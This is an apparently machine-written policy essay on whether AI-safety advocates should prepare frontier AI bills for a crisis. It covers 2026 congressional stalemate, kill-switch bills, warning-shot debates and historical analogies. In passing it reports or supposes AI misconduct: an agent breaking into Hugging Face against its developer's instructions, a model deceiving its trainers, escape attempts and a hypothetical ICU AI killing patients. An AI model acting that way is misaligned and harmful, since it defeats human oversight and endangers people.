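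Meanwhile, Republican leaders argued that no law was needed. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune himself doubted that his bill would get "any traction", and several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on September 15 had barely touched on the subject. At the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said.

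On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company, not the government, would control. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

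Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended for a technology that would soon be everywhere. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, as quoted in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy turned this down because another study could delay action further. In effect, he rejected a weak measure now to hold out for a better one later, and got neither. The loss was small, though, because a study committee would have imposed no duty on anyone.

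Lau and colleagues count two such requests for unanimous consent that month, both blocked by Republicans. In the other, Cruz blocked a bill to create an AI safety board. Because a single senator can defeat these requests, neither episode shows how many senators would have voted for the bills. Nobody forced a recorded vote on a frontier safety measure, which shows at most that leaders did not think one was worth floor time.

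### The executive branch and the states

The White House offered an agreement instead of a law. On September 29 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord on frontier safety. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These audits are a voluntary version of those in the FRONTIER Act, without the act's penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the government cannot fine a company that ignores it.

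The Senate talks were reported to be at a standstill on the morning the accord was signed, so the signing itself does not explain their failure. The prospect of an accord may still have contributed. Two weeks earlier, Johnson had told reporters that he and the president were summoning AI executives to the White House, and a senator unsure about a difficult vote could reasonably have waited to see what the meeting produced.

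In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the end of January. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

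The administration had already shown in June that it could restrict a model without new legislation. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Lieu's office later cited the episode as a reason for his bill, since the government had to use a law written for another purpose. But the episode also makes a new statute less urgent for anyone willing to let the president adapt existing laws.

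States did more than Congress. In early September, California's governor signed one law on certifying independent AI evaluators and another on registering AI auditors. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Both states were free to act because Congress had not passed the June draft or anything like it.

### The midterms and the next Congress

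Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they also won the Senate majority. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. The pollsters asked about AI and data centers together, so it's unclear how many voters were thinking about rogue agents and how many about their electricity bills. New members elected to stop data centers may have little interest in audits of frontier models.

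The new Congress will have more people who know about AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 as a California state senator, won a House seat. In November a group of House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause and advise Congress on a response. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, but it could give members another source of information. In July they had to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

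Oversight will probably come before legislation. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to a National Law Review analysis of the new Congress. This is only a request for now, but in January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas, which gives developers a reason to comply. The arrangement would achieve some of what a reporting law would without needing the president's signature, but it would last only while the committees stayed interested and their party kept its majority.

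Senate Democrats have promised more than that. They reelected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1, and his spokeswoman spoke of delivering "comprehensive legislation". Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits of models before release and mandatory incident reporting. But Democrats have not agreed on how to write such a bill. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for a special Senate committee to bring the work together, but other Democrats withheld their support and Cruz said the idea "makes no sense". Cruz also said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

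Trump can veto bills until January 2029. The National Law Review analysis therefore gives the best odds to bills on subjects with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and chip exports, and suggests that a comprehensive AI law may not pass "absent a major AI incident". By that forecast, the summer's incidents barely changed the prospects of a pre-drafted comprehensive bill.

Of the AI proposals in Congress in 2026, chip export restrictions came closest to becoming law. After a scandal in the fall over Nvidia's dealings with China, lawmakers circulated revised language from four existing bills to include in the annual defense act. One provision would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress had not completed the defense act by December 1. The language would restrict who can buy chips but would not impose safety requirements on American developers.

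The chip restrictions are nonetheless a good example of how Congress uses text prepared in advance. The bills already existed, the scandal embarrassed an administration that had approved sales, and a must-pass bill was available within weeks to carry them. Speaker Johnson supported the restrictions, though he opposed regulating AI developers. The frontier safety bills also had existing text and a shock of their own, but they lacked comparable support from the leadership.

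### What kept a bill from passing

Senators most often cited a lack of time. The House was in session only for the week of September 14 before it left for the campaign, and John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the schedule was tight and there were other priorities. This explains why Congress didn't act in September, but not why it didn't act in the lame-duck session. Senators had introduced the energy permitting bill only in September, according to Crowell & Moring, yet the Senate voted to advance it on November 9. The Senate found time for that bill because enough members of both parties already agreed on it. The current Congress has also failed at more routine work, letting a major foreign surveillance law lapse in June after repeated deadlocks, even though it knew the deadline in advance.

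The FRONTIER Act lost the support of some Democrats and safety groups because it would preempt state laws. But preemption cannot be the only reason the bills stalled. The AI Kill Switch Act did not advance either, even though it has no clause displacing state safety laws and several safety groups endorsed it. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass that bill within the year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

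Trump's opposition probably mattered more. No AI bill reached him to veto, but Republican leaders had little reason to spend floor time on a measure that he might reject and that divided their party shortly before an election. His influence had limits, since Thune, Hawley and Kennedy all kept working on bills after he dismissed the issue. The year's events don't show whether Trump would have signed one of those bills if it had reached the floor with broad support, opposed it or accepted a weaker version.

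Nobody reported a death from the summer's incidents. Congress legislated after the SolarWinds hack, which killed nobody, but not after Sandy Hook, so the record does not support a general rule that only a lethal disaster can get Congress to act, though some advocates will conclude this. Deaths would increase the pressure to legislate, but they would not alone settle what the law should contain.

That disagreement about content seems to me the wrong thing to call a drafting problem, because there was no shortage of drafts.

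Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge, Trahan would choose the Commerce Department, and Lieu would choose the Department of Homeland Security. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. Trahan said in September that Commerce would do the work in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The sponsors had not agreed on who should hold power when the incidents drew attention to AI, and Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support.

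### What each side can claim

The incidents drew enough attention that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and a federal agency issued subpoenas. Advocates of waiting could still argue that only a larger shock would change the minds of Republican leaders. That may be true, but unless they say beforehand how large a shock would be enough, the claim is hard to test, because they can explain away every incident that Congress ignores.

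They can also say that Congress still has an opportunity to respond. Congress took well over a year to legislate after the SolarWinds hack and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. At the same pace, a law responding to the Hugging Face incident would arrive in late 2027. That Congress didn't pass one in five months that included an election is therefore weak evidence that the opportunity has gone.

The events rule out the simplest argument for drafting a bill in advance, which is that Congress will adopt whatever finished text is available when a shock comes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was almost a year old by September 2026, and the June draft ran to 269 pages, but the leadership, the committees and the president still did not agree. An advocate who wants to use the next shock would do better to spend the time before it persuading two or three committee leaders to accept the same regulator than perfecting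 another draft.

Advocates of acting now can argue that a comprehensive bill had no chance, since even Kennedy's modest bill failed. But that failure also weakens their case, which depends on narrow measures being able to pass. No narrow frontier safety measure passed that year, even though the public was unusually worried. Advocates can fairly reply that a single objection blocked Kennedy's bill and it never got a vote, but small bills are supposed to pass easily under the procedure that allowed that objection.

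In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the nine private forums that Schumer held for senators in 2023, which gave technology executives extraordinary access and excluded the public. They argue that without open hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act, and that this contributed to the failure of several bipartisan AI bills. Public ignorance is a doubtful explanation for 2026, when most Americans already told pollsters that they wanted more regulation. But public hearings might have laid the groundwork for a law by forcing senators to settle earlier which agency should be in charge and what it should be able to demand.

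A federal reporting law would have helped more directly. Congress learned of the incidents when the companies announced them and had no independent account of how often such incidents happened. A reporting law might not have led to stronger legislation by December, since the president and the Speaker would still have objected, but it would have given the sponsors better evidence and left less of the initiative to the developers.

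Holding out brought one improvement in 2026, because of an election. Trahan's November outline met the Democratic objection to overriding stricter state laws, though her terms are not yet law. Advocates can also plan around an election because its date is known years in advance.

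## What if no usable window ever opens?

Elections come on schedule, but disasters don't, and an advocate who holds a comprehensive bill for a disaster needs more than the disaster. A crisis window is usable only if it opens early enough, and about the right problem, for the bill to pass and still reduce the risk. For that, five conditions have to hold:

- **Shock:** an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, in a way the public notices.
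- **Timing:** this happens while a law could still help.
- **Attribution:** people blame AI, and not a faulty software update or a foreign army.
- **Lesson:** they conclude that frontier developers need binding rules, when they could as easily conclude that the country needs better firewalls.
- **Capacity:** the leadership, the committees and the president accept the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber will override him.

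In the summer of 2026 there was a shock that the developers themselves attributed to their models, and Congress still passed nothing. A larger shock might also fail to open a usable window, because a different condition might not be met.

### Doubts about warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, doubt that a disaster could both leave time to act and teach officials the right lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that humanity would already have lost by the time it faced a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and officials would draw lessons about weak systems.

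If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that the danger had always come from bad users, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

The first step of this argument relies on the disputed premise that a superintelligence would succeed at its first serious attempt. The strength of the rest depends on what the bill is for. To support a permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed, voters would have to reason from a weak system to a far stronger one. They wouldn't have to do that to support an audit bill, because audits are supposed to prevent harms like a weapon made with a model's help. So the argument is much stronger against waiting to pass a ban than against waiting to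 pass something like the FRONTIER Act.

Yudkowsky and Soares see a precedent in research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Some experts had warned about this research before COVID-19, and afterwards many scientists thought a laboratory leak was at least possible. Yet in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it continued largely unrestricted around the world, though they acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. President Trump had ordered restrictions that May, a very slow response given that the pandemic had begun five years earlier.

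Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that supports having a bill drafted before a crisis. After September 11, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, though Iraq had not carried them out. Politicians might likewise use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares still conclude that people should prepare and press for a halt now, without counting on a disaster.

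In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern raises a different problem, which is how people interpret an incident that hurt nobody. In February 2023, Microsoft's new search chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. Microsoft adjusted the product, and people made jokes and songs about it. Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether Sydney tried to manipulate people or just had a minor bug that engineers fixed in a few days.

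The same near miss can even reassure people. Some cite the Cold War's false alarms as proof that nuclear war was never likely, since no city was destroyed. Gwern adds that investigators of industrial accidents usually find a series of earlier warnings, which staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad followed. People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore committing to very little, because they will decide later what counts as one.

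This argument applies much less to disasters than to near misses, since Gwern would call an incident that killed people a disaster. Even a harmless event can sometimes convince a whole country. Sputnik hurt nobody in October 1957, and informed Americans already knew that Soviet rocketry was advancing, but within a year Congress had created NASA and put large sums into science education. Congress responded by speeding up American technology, though, and an AI shock that frightened Americans about China could likewise speed up AI development.

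An advocate can partly answer Gwern's objection by publishing in advance a list of incidents that should trigger action. Developers would still dispute whether a given incident was on the list. But they would find it harder to dismiss an agent's escape from a test as a trivial bug if they had agreed beforehand that such an escape would not be trivial.

### Which shocks would favor frontier rules?

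People who favor preparing for warning shots think survivable AI failures are more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might make a clumsy escape attempt before it is replaced rather than wait until it could succeed. AI abilities are also uneven, so an agent that is excellent at hacking may badly misjudge whether anyone is watching. And if progress is gradual, imperfect systems will have more years in which to fail in public. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this view fairly well.

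These are good reasons to expect more shocks, but whether one would produce a law on frontier developers depends heavily on the kind of shock.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would get everyone's attention, but it would be difficult to prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a model's help might carry no sign of it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, but the developer might have deleted them or might prefer not to look. If the attacker ran a downloadable model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of them. Governments would also be busy with the pandemic for a year or more while AI development continued. AI tools would probably help design the vaccine, which would make the public more grateful for AI than afraid of it.

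Investigators have a better chance of showing that AI was involved in a cyberattack on infrastructure, because the attack leaves logs and an AI agent works faster than a person can. The attention an attack gets depends on how much it disrupts daily life. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing and office computers, the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the American Southeast lined up for gasoline.

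It is hard to predict what lesson people would draw from an AI-assisted cyberattack. They already expect cyberattacks, so if the attacks worsen gradually, there may never be a single moment of alarm. More AI is also the obvious remedy. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of a spying campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defense. And if a hostile government were behind an attack, Congress would probably direct its anger at that government.

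Military uses of AI are even less likely to create an opening for a comprehensive bill. If an autonomous drone beat ten human-piloted ones, generals would be alarmed, but they would respond by wanting more autonomous drones. Armed robots controlling an American crowd would frighten many more people, but those people would likely blame the police department and the robot's manufacturer, and might overlook the developer of the underlying model.

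The shock most likely to help a comprehensive frontier bill would be an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions and doing lasting damage to a service people use every day, with the developer's own records showing how it happened. The main element missing from the 2026 incidents was the damage. Few events would meet all these conditions, and an advocate has no acceptable way to make one more likely.

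A window might also open without a disaster. Rapid job losses could turn voters against AI companies, or officials could see advanced AI as a threat to themselves and respond as they would to a rival power. Governments took the atomic bomb seriously, though by working to build it, years before anyone detonated one.

### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model shows how quickly these doubts add up. Suppose that shocks arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

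If shocks occur at a rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average, and the country has three years in which a law could still help, the chance of at least one shock in that time is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent. Suppose 30 percent of shocks open a usable window, as would happen if 80 percent came in time, people blamed AI for 75 percent of those, and half of the remainder led people to a conclusion that supports the bill. If Congress then passes a ready bill 40 percent of the time, the overall chance of passage, counting only one shock, is 0.78 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 9 percent.

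In this calculation, the advocate gets only one chance, however many shocks occur. If every shock is instead a new chance, laws arrive at random at a rate of 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.06 per year. The chance of getting at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.06*t*).

| Years available | At least one shock | Bill passes, one chance only | Bill passes, every shock a fresh chance |
|---|---|---|---|
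| 1 | 39% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 78% | 9% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 12% | 45% |

If a comprehensive bill gets only one chance, extra time soon stops helping, because a shock is nearly certain within five years and the probability of success can never exceed 12 percent. Extra time helps a great deal if each shock brings a new chance. Someone who expects dangerous systems in ten years therefore has a much better reason to wait than someone who expects them in three, although people with short timelines are often the most attracted to a sweeping bill.

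Which column applies depends on why shocks fail. If the first fails through bad luck, such as a war breaking out the same week, the next gives the bill an independent chance. If it fails because the president would veto any AI bill, later shocks will also fail until he leaves office, so the advocate effectively has one chance. In an intermediate case, there is a 30 percent chance that Congress responds to AI shocks at all, and if it does, it passes the bill after 40 percent of them. The chance of passage within three years is then about 14 percent.

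Shocks can also affect one another. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite found that windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem, which would make later shocks more useful than the first. Gwern's account of Sydney suggests instead that people get used to shocks. If repetition doubled the usable share of all shocks to 60 percent, the three-year figure with fresh chances would rise from 16 to 30 percent. If familiarity halved the share, the figure would fall to 9 percent.

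Congress also needs time to pass a law after a shock. It took 15 months to pass the cyberattack reporting law after the SolarWinds hack. At that pace, only a shock in the first 21 months of a three-year period could produce a law within that period. That lowers the two three-year figures to about 7 and 10 percent, before counting the time a new agency would need to hire engineers.

Better drafting can only raise the chance that Congress passes the bill once a usable window opens. Even if passage were then certain, the chance of the bill passing within three years would be only 23 percent with a single opportunity and 36 percent with new ones. Most of the risk in waiting is that no usable window will open.

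The inputs are open to question. An advocate who counts every alarming incident as a shock will estimate a higher rate of shocks, but then has to accept that a smaller share of them open a window. Breaking an event into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is, because the steps are connected. For example, a disaster that shut down the East Coast's power would be easier to notice and would also put far more pressure on Congress. Someone who expects a shock of that size might say that 70 percent of shocks would open a usable window and that a ready bill would pass 80 percent of the time, which gives a more than 40 percent chance of passage over three years. The model is mainly a way to get an optimist to state which of these numbers she believes, and why.

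### Kennedy and Nixon's health plan

Politicians have also waited for an election in the hope of passing a better bill. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, or at least his allies, did this with health insurance in the 1970s. In 1971 President Nixon proposed requiring employers to cover their workers through private insurance. Kennedy wanted the government to insure everyone and pay for it through taxes. He dismissed Nixon's plan as a partnership "between the administration and insurance companies", according to KFF Health News' *A Timeline of Kennedy’s Health Care Achievements And Disappointments*.

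By 1974 the two sides were much closer. Nixon wanted an achievement to offset the Watergate scandal, and his plan had grown to include more government help for the uninsured. Kennedy saw that he lacked the votes for a fully public system, so he and Wilbur Mills, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House tax committee, wrote a compromise that gave private insurers a role. Their staffs then met secretly with Nixon's in a church near the Capitol. Stuart Altman, a health adviser to Nixon, later told PBS NewsHour that everyone in the church thought they had an agreement, but that it fell apart when it reached "broader politics" (Kane, 2012, *Conversation*).

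Labor unions were a large part of why the talks failed. HuffPost's *When Kennedy Nearly Achieved The "Cause Of His Life"* quotes Altman's recollection that the unions wanted insurers excluded, expected a Democrat to win the presidency in 1976, and "just said no". Kennedy may have been less willing to compromise than this suggests, since WBUR's *Kennedy's 40 Year Push for Universal Coverage* (2009) reports that he never accepted the employer requirement in those talks. After Nixon resigned, Mills got a version of the plan through his committee 13 to 12, but he thought the margin was too narrow to take it to the full House. That October, police stopped his car at two in the morning and a stripper jumped out of it into the Tidal Basin. He later lost his chairmanship.

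As the unions had forecast, Democrats won the White House in 1976 and kept large majorities in Congress. But Jimmy Carter wanted to keep insurance tied to employment and proceed in stages. He feared that Kennedy's bill would cost at least $100 billion, and he didn't think it could pass, as Bird recounts in *The Outlier*. Congress passed no general health insurance law until the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Altman told Bowser that it was modeled on Nixon's plan.

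Kennedy later moved toward Nixon's position. By September 2002 he had given up on a government-run system and was about to introduce a bill requiring most employers to provide insurance, according to a Roll Call column that PNHP reposted as *Kennedy and Breaux on side track* (2002). In Mother Jones's *Kennedy and Health Care Then and Now* (2009), the historian Alvin Felzenberg says Kennedy called his failure to make a deal his "biggest regret". The Richard Nixon Foundation's *More On Ted Kennedy, Nixon, And Health Care* includes a magazine passage that also says he regretted rejecting the plan. Both accounts of his regret are secondhand, and the foundation has an interest in Nixon's reputation.

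The expected event happened on time, but the window was still unusable because the new president wanted a different bill. Advocates who expect the Congress of 2027 or the president elected in 2028 to give them a comprehensive AI law should first find out what those people would pass or sign.

The case doesn't prove that Kennedy could have passed a law in 1974. The American Medical Association called even his compromise with Mills socialist, Nixon's health secretary resisted many of the concessions, and a one-vote margin in committee was a poor start. Michael Todt, who compared health reform in Canada and the United States, attributes Congress's failure in those years to ideological differences, even though two presidents and many organizations supported national insurance.

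Nixon was also offering a broad plan, so refusing it was more like rejecting the FRONTIER Act than rejecting a reporting bill. Congress could still extend coverage in 2010, although many people had gone without insurance in the meantime. A frontier AI law passed 36 years late might come after the harms it was meant to prevent.

### Privacy after Equifax and Cambridge Analytica

The United States has no general privacy law, even after two large shocks. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 147 million people. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook estimated the number at up to 87 million.

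Most of the conditions for a usable window were met. Nobody doubted which companies were responsible, a law could still have protected people, and many members of Congress concluded that the country needed one. The Obama administration had published a draft privacy bill in 2015, so legislative text was available too. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before both chambers in April 2018, and senators introduced several bills.

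Congress passed a much smaller measure. In May 2018, as part of a law that mainly loosened rules for banks, it required credit bureaus to freeze people's files for free on request. The Senate had already voted 51 to 50, less than seven weeks after Equifax's disclosure, to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group.

Comprehensive privacy bills kept failing over the same two questions, whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue. In July 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not bring it to the floor, saying it offered less protection than the law in California, her home state. Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she and the House committee's Republican chair agreed on a new draft, but the House committee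 canceled its vote after House Republican leaders objected.

This is good evidence that a shock, a clear culprit and a finished bill are not enough when Congress can't settle a dispute over preemption, which also divides supporters of AI bills. It is weaker evidence about waiting as a strategy, because few privacy advocates were holding a bill back for a disaster. Narrow federal measures did little better. Members of Congress have proposed a national rule on notifying data breach victims since the mid-2000s, but by 2018 every state had such a law and Congress still had not passed one. Neither scandal killed anyone or stopped daily life, so a worse AI disaster might do more to get a law passed.

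The window did open in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had funded a privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot. After the Cambridge Analytica news, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it. The legislature passed a somewhat milder law in June, within hours of his deadline to withdraw the measure. Californians gained protections that most Americans still lacked, and their representatives had a state law to defend whenever Congress considered a weaker federal one.

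## Does preparing for a crisis cost advocates their credibility?

Mactaggart's privacy measure was heading for California's ballot whether or not a scandal broke, so nobody could accuse him of waiting for one. An advocate who holds an AI bill for a disaster is easier to attack. Opponents can say she hopes people will get hurt, is using a disaster to pass what she already wanted, or is exaggerating an incident to fit her bill.

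Outsiders can only infer whether an advocate hopes for harm. They will readily infer that she does if she opposes a law that might prevent accidents because she expects an accident to win votes for a better one. Drafting a bill in advance is no evidence of such a hope, just as writing an earthquake plan is no evidence that city officials want an earthquake.

When advocates use a disaster to pass an old proposal, the public record usually shows it, so they may as well admit it. Doing this can be honest. An engineer who wanted sprinklers in apartment buildings before a fatal fire has better evidence for them afterward. But she is being dishonest if she implies that sprinklers would have made a difference in that fire when she knows they wouldn't have.

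An advocate's motives don't affect whether a claim about what an AI system did is true. Sincerity does little to prevent exaggeration, because people who have predicted a disaster for years may be especially quick to think they see one.

### Elmore's objections and the replies

The accusation of hoping for harm has also come from inside the safety movement. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that allies keep telling her "we just have to hope for warning shots". In her 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she compares them to people waiting for the cavalry. She thinks the hope is callous and distracts campaigners from preventing disasters.

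Her other objections are strategic. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has decided their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another a bad firmware update, and a dead patient's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people ask whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all, and the public worries less about the next such story.

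Elmore argues that an event warns people only if they already know it would confirm the danger, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her because she knew why many linguists had expected such fluent speech to be much harder to achieve. She quit her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later.

She contrasts this with an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively toward its trainers. She says safety researchers had once agreed that such deception would be a reason to stop development, but when it appeared, they argued over whether it was quite what they had meant. She concludes that advocates should spend the time before a disaster teaching the public a general view of AI's dangers, which is also the work her group does.

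The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits her account. OpenAI soon named its own agent as the intruder, so there was little of the confusion she expects about causes. But people did disagree about what should follow.

In the comments, Stefan Torges pointed to political science research on how shocks change policy, and said ChatGPT had set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. Another commenter proposed that advocates hope for windows of opportunity instead of warning shots, and keep proposals ready for them. Changing the phrase solves the moral problem of hoping for a disaster only if some windows open without one, as they do after elections.

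Elmore replied that she agreed with the commenter's suggestions and saw no conflict with her post. She objects to relying on a disaster to persuade people, and an advocate could follow all her advice and still have a bill drafted in advance. A third commenter thought accidents were useful mainly to engineers, who could study them as investigators study plane crashes. That is a reason to want accidents reported and investigated, without wanting more of them.

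### Competing accounts of a crisis

Political scientists treat exploiting crises as a normal part of politics. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) drew on 15 cases to identify why some crises damage officeholders or change policies and others don't. In their account, officials and their critics both try to escape blame, gain support and advance the policies they favor. The two sides compete to define what happened, who was responsible and what the lessons are, in what the researchers call a framing contest.

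An advocate who keeps quiet out of decency leaves others, including the developer, to explain the crisis. Calls for delay are not neutral either. Two days after a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, Senator Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, called talk of gun legislation "premature" and said it was "particularly inappropriate to politicize events like this", according to Quartz's *The best time to talk about gun control*. He may have been sincere, but delay also suited anyone content with the existing law.

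Speaking up does not guarantee success. In *From Crisis to Reform?*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) warn against too much optimism about reform after a crisis, because much depends on whose account of the crisis prevails.

A false or careless account can do lasting damage. In March 2004, three days before a Spanish election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government, which had taken a hard line against the Basque separatist group ETA, kept blaming ETA while evidence against Islamist terrorists mounted. It had led in the polls but lost the election. Anger over the Iraq war also moved votes, so nobody knows how many the government lost by blaming the wrong group. An AI advocate would make a similar mistake by announcing that a rogue agent had caused a blackout if investigators then found that a person had been in control throughout.

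Exaggeration is often subtler than this. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, Greenpeace published an article titled "Two Massive Hurricanes in Two Weeks Is Not a Coincidence, It's Climate Change". The Prindle Institute's *Making Sense in the Face of Tragedy* notes that the title may mislead, though many people would think the connection between hurricanes and climate change deserved a national discussion. Warming can make hurricanes more destructive without explaining why two came within two weeks.

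### How the public judges such appeals

There is little direct evidence on how these appeals affect a speaker's credibility, and the closest experiments test something else. A good experiment would present the same proposal to some people a day after a tragedy and to others a year after it, then ask whether they trusted the person making it.

Hai and Perlman (2022), in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, gave a representative sample of American adults a short account of the 2020 wildfires in the West. Participants then read a politician's statement about the damage and the need for action. In one version, the politician added that climate change had made the fires more severe. Republicans who read that version thought the politician less capable of handling weather disasters and were less supportive of protecting against similar ones.

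The second effect should worry AI advocates more. A senator who blamed a blackout on AI might lose support even for grid protections that would be worthwhile whatever the cause. But the experiment tested claims about a disputed cause, not the timing of an appeal. It also concerned climate change, which divides the parties far more than AI does.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty comes mainly from people who already doubt the cause. In one with 1,504 participants, climate skeptics resisted a news article that emphasized climate change's role in recent hurricanes, wildfires or blizzards, and those who resisted it tended to think the hazard was less severe. Another experiment had more than 10,000 participants in India, Britain and the United States. Telling some of them how much more likely climate change had made heat waves or floods raised the share who accepted the connection by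 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Advocates who can quantify AI's part in an incident may persuade more people than those who only assert it.

*Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry ran in the fall of 2024 with 3,000 American adults in five groups. One group read nothing, and the other four read about a fictional mass shooting. Three of those four also read a Republican politician's response, which was different for each group. The politician offered condolences, blamed mental illness and criminals, or backed "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from dangerous people. None of these responses changed support for six gun policies, even among Republicans. The researchers measured opinions about policy but not about the politician, so a response could still have reduced trust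 in the politician.

Feelings right after a real attack may be less settled. University of Kansas' *Anxiety surrounding mass shootings does briefly close ideological divides* (2018) describes a national survey that began within a week of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. About a quarter of respondents reported significant anxiety, and the researchers concluded that anxiety briefly narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. But the anxious respondents may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the shooting.

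The narrowing of partisan differences probably doesn't last through the debate that follows. In Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019), the political scientist Brian Schaffner says legislators in safe districts worry more about primary voters than about broader opinion, and the article adds that partisans mostly follow their own party's politicians. Party leaders have not yet told voters which side to take on frontier AI, so an appeal after an incident probably hurts advocates' credibility less now than it would on guns or climate. That could change if Republican voters adopt Trump's view that fears of an AI takeover are a hoax.

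### The reputation of the PATRIOT Act

Russ Feingold of Wisconsin was the only senator to vote against the USA PATRIOT Act. On the day the Senate passed it, he said that some of the administration's proposals came from an FBI wish list that Congress had already rejected. Civil liberties groups made the same complaint for years. Several hundred cities and counties, and a few states, passed resolutions criticizing the law.

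The complaint did the act's sponsors little visible harm. President Bush campaigned for reelection in 2004 on renewing the act, and won. Sensenbrenner kept his House seat until he retired in 2021. In Gallup polls from 2003 and 2004, only about a quarter of Americans said the law went too far. Feingold, who opposed the act, also won reelection in 2004, so his opposition did him little harm either.

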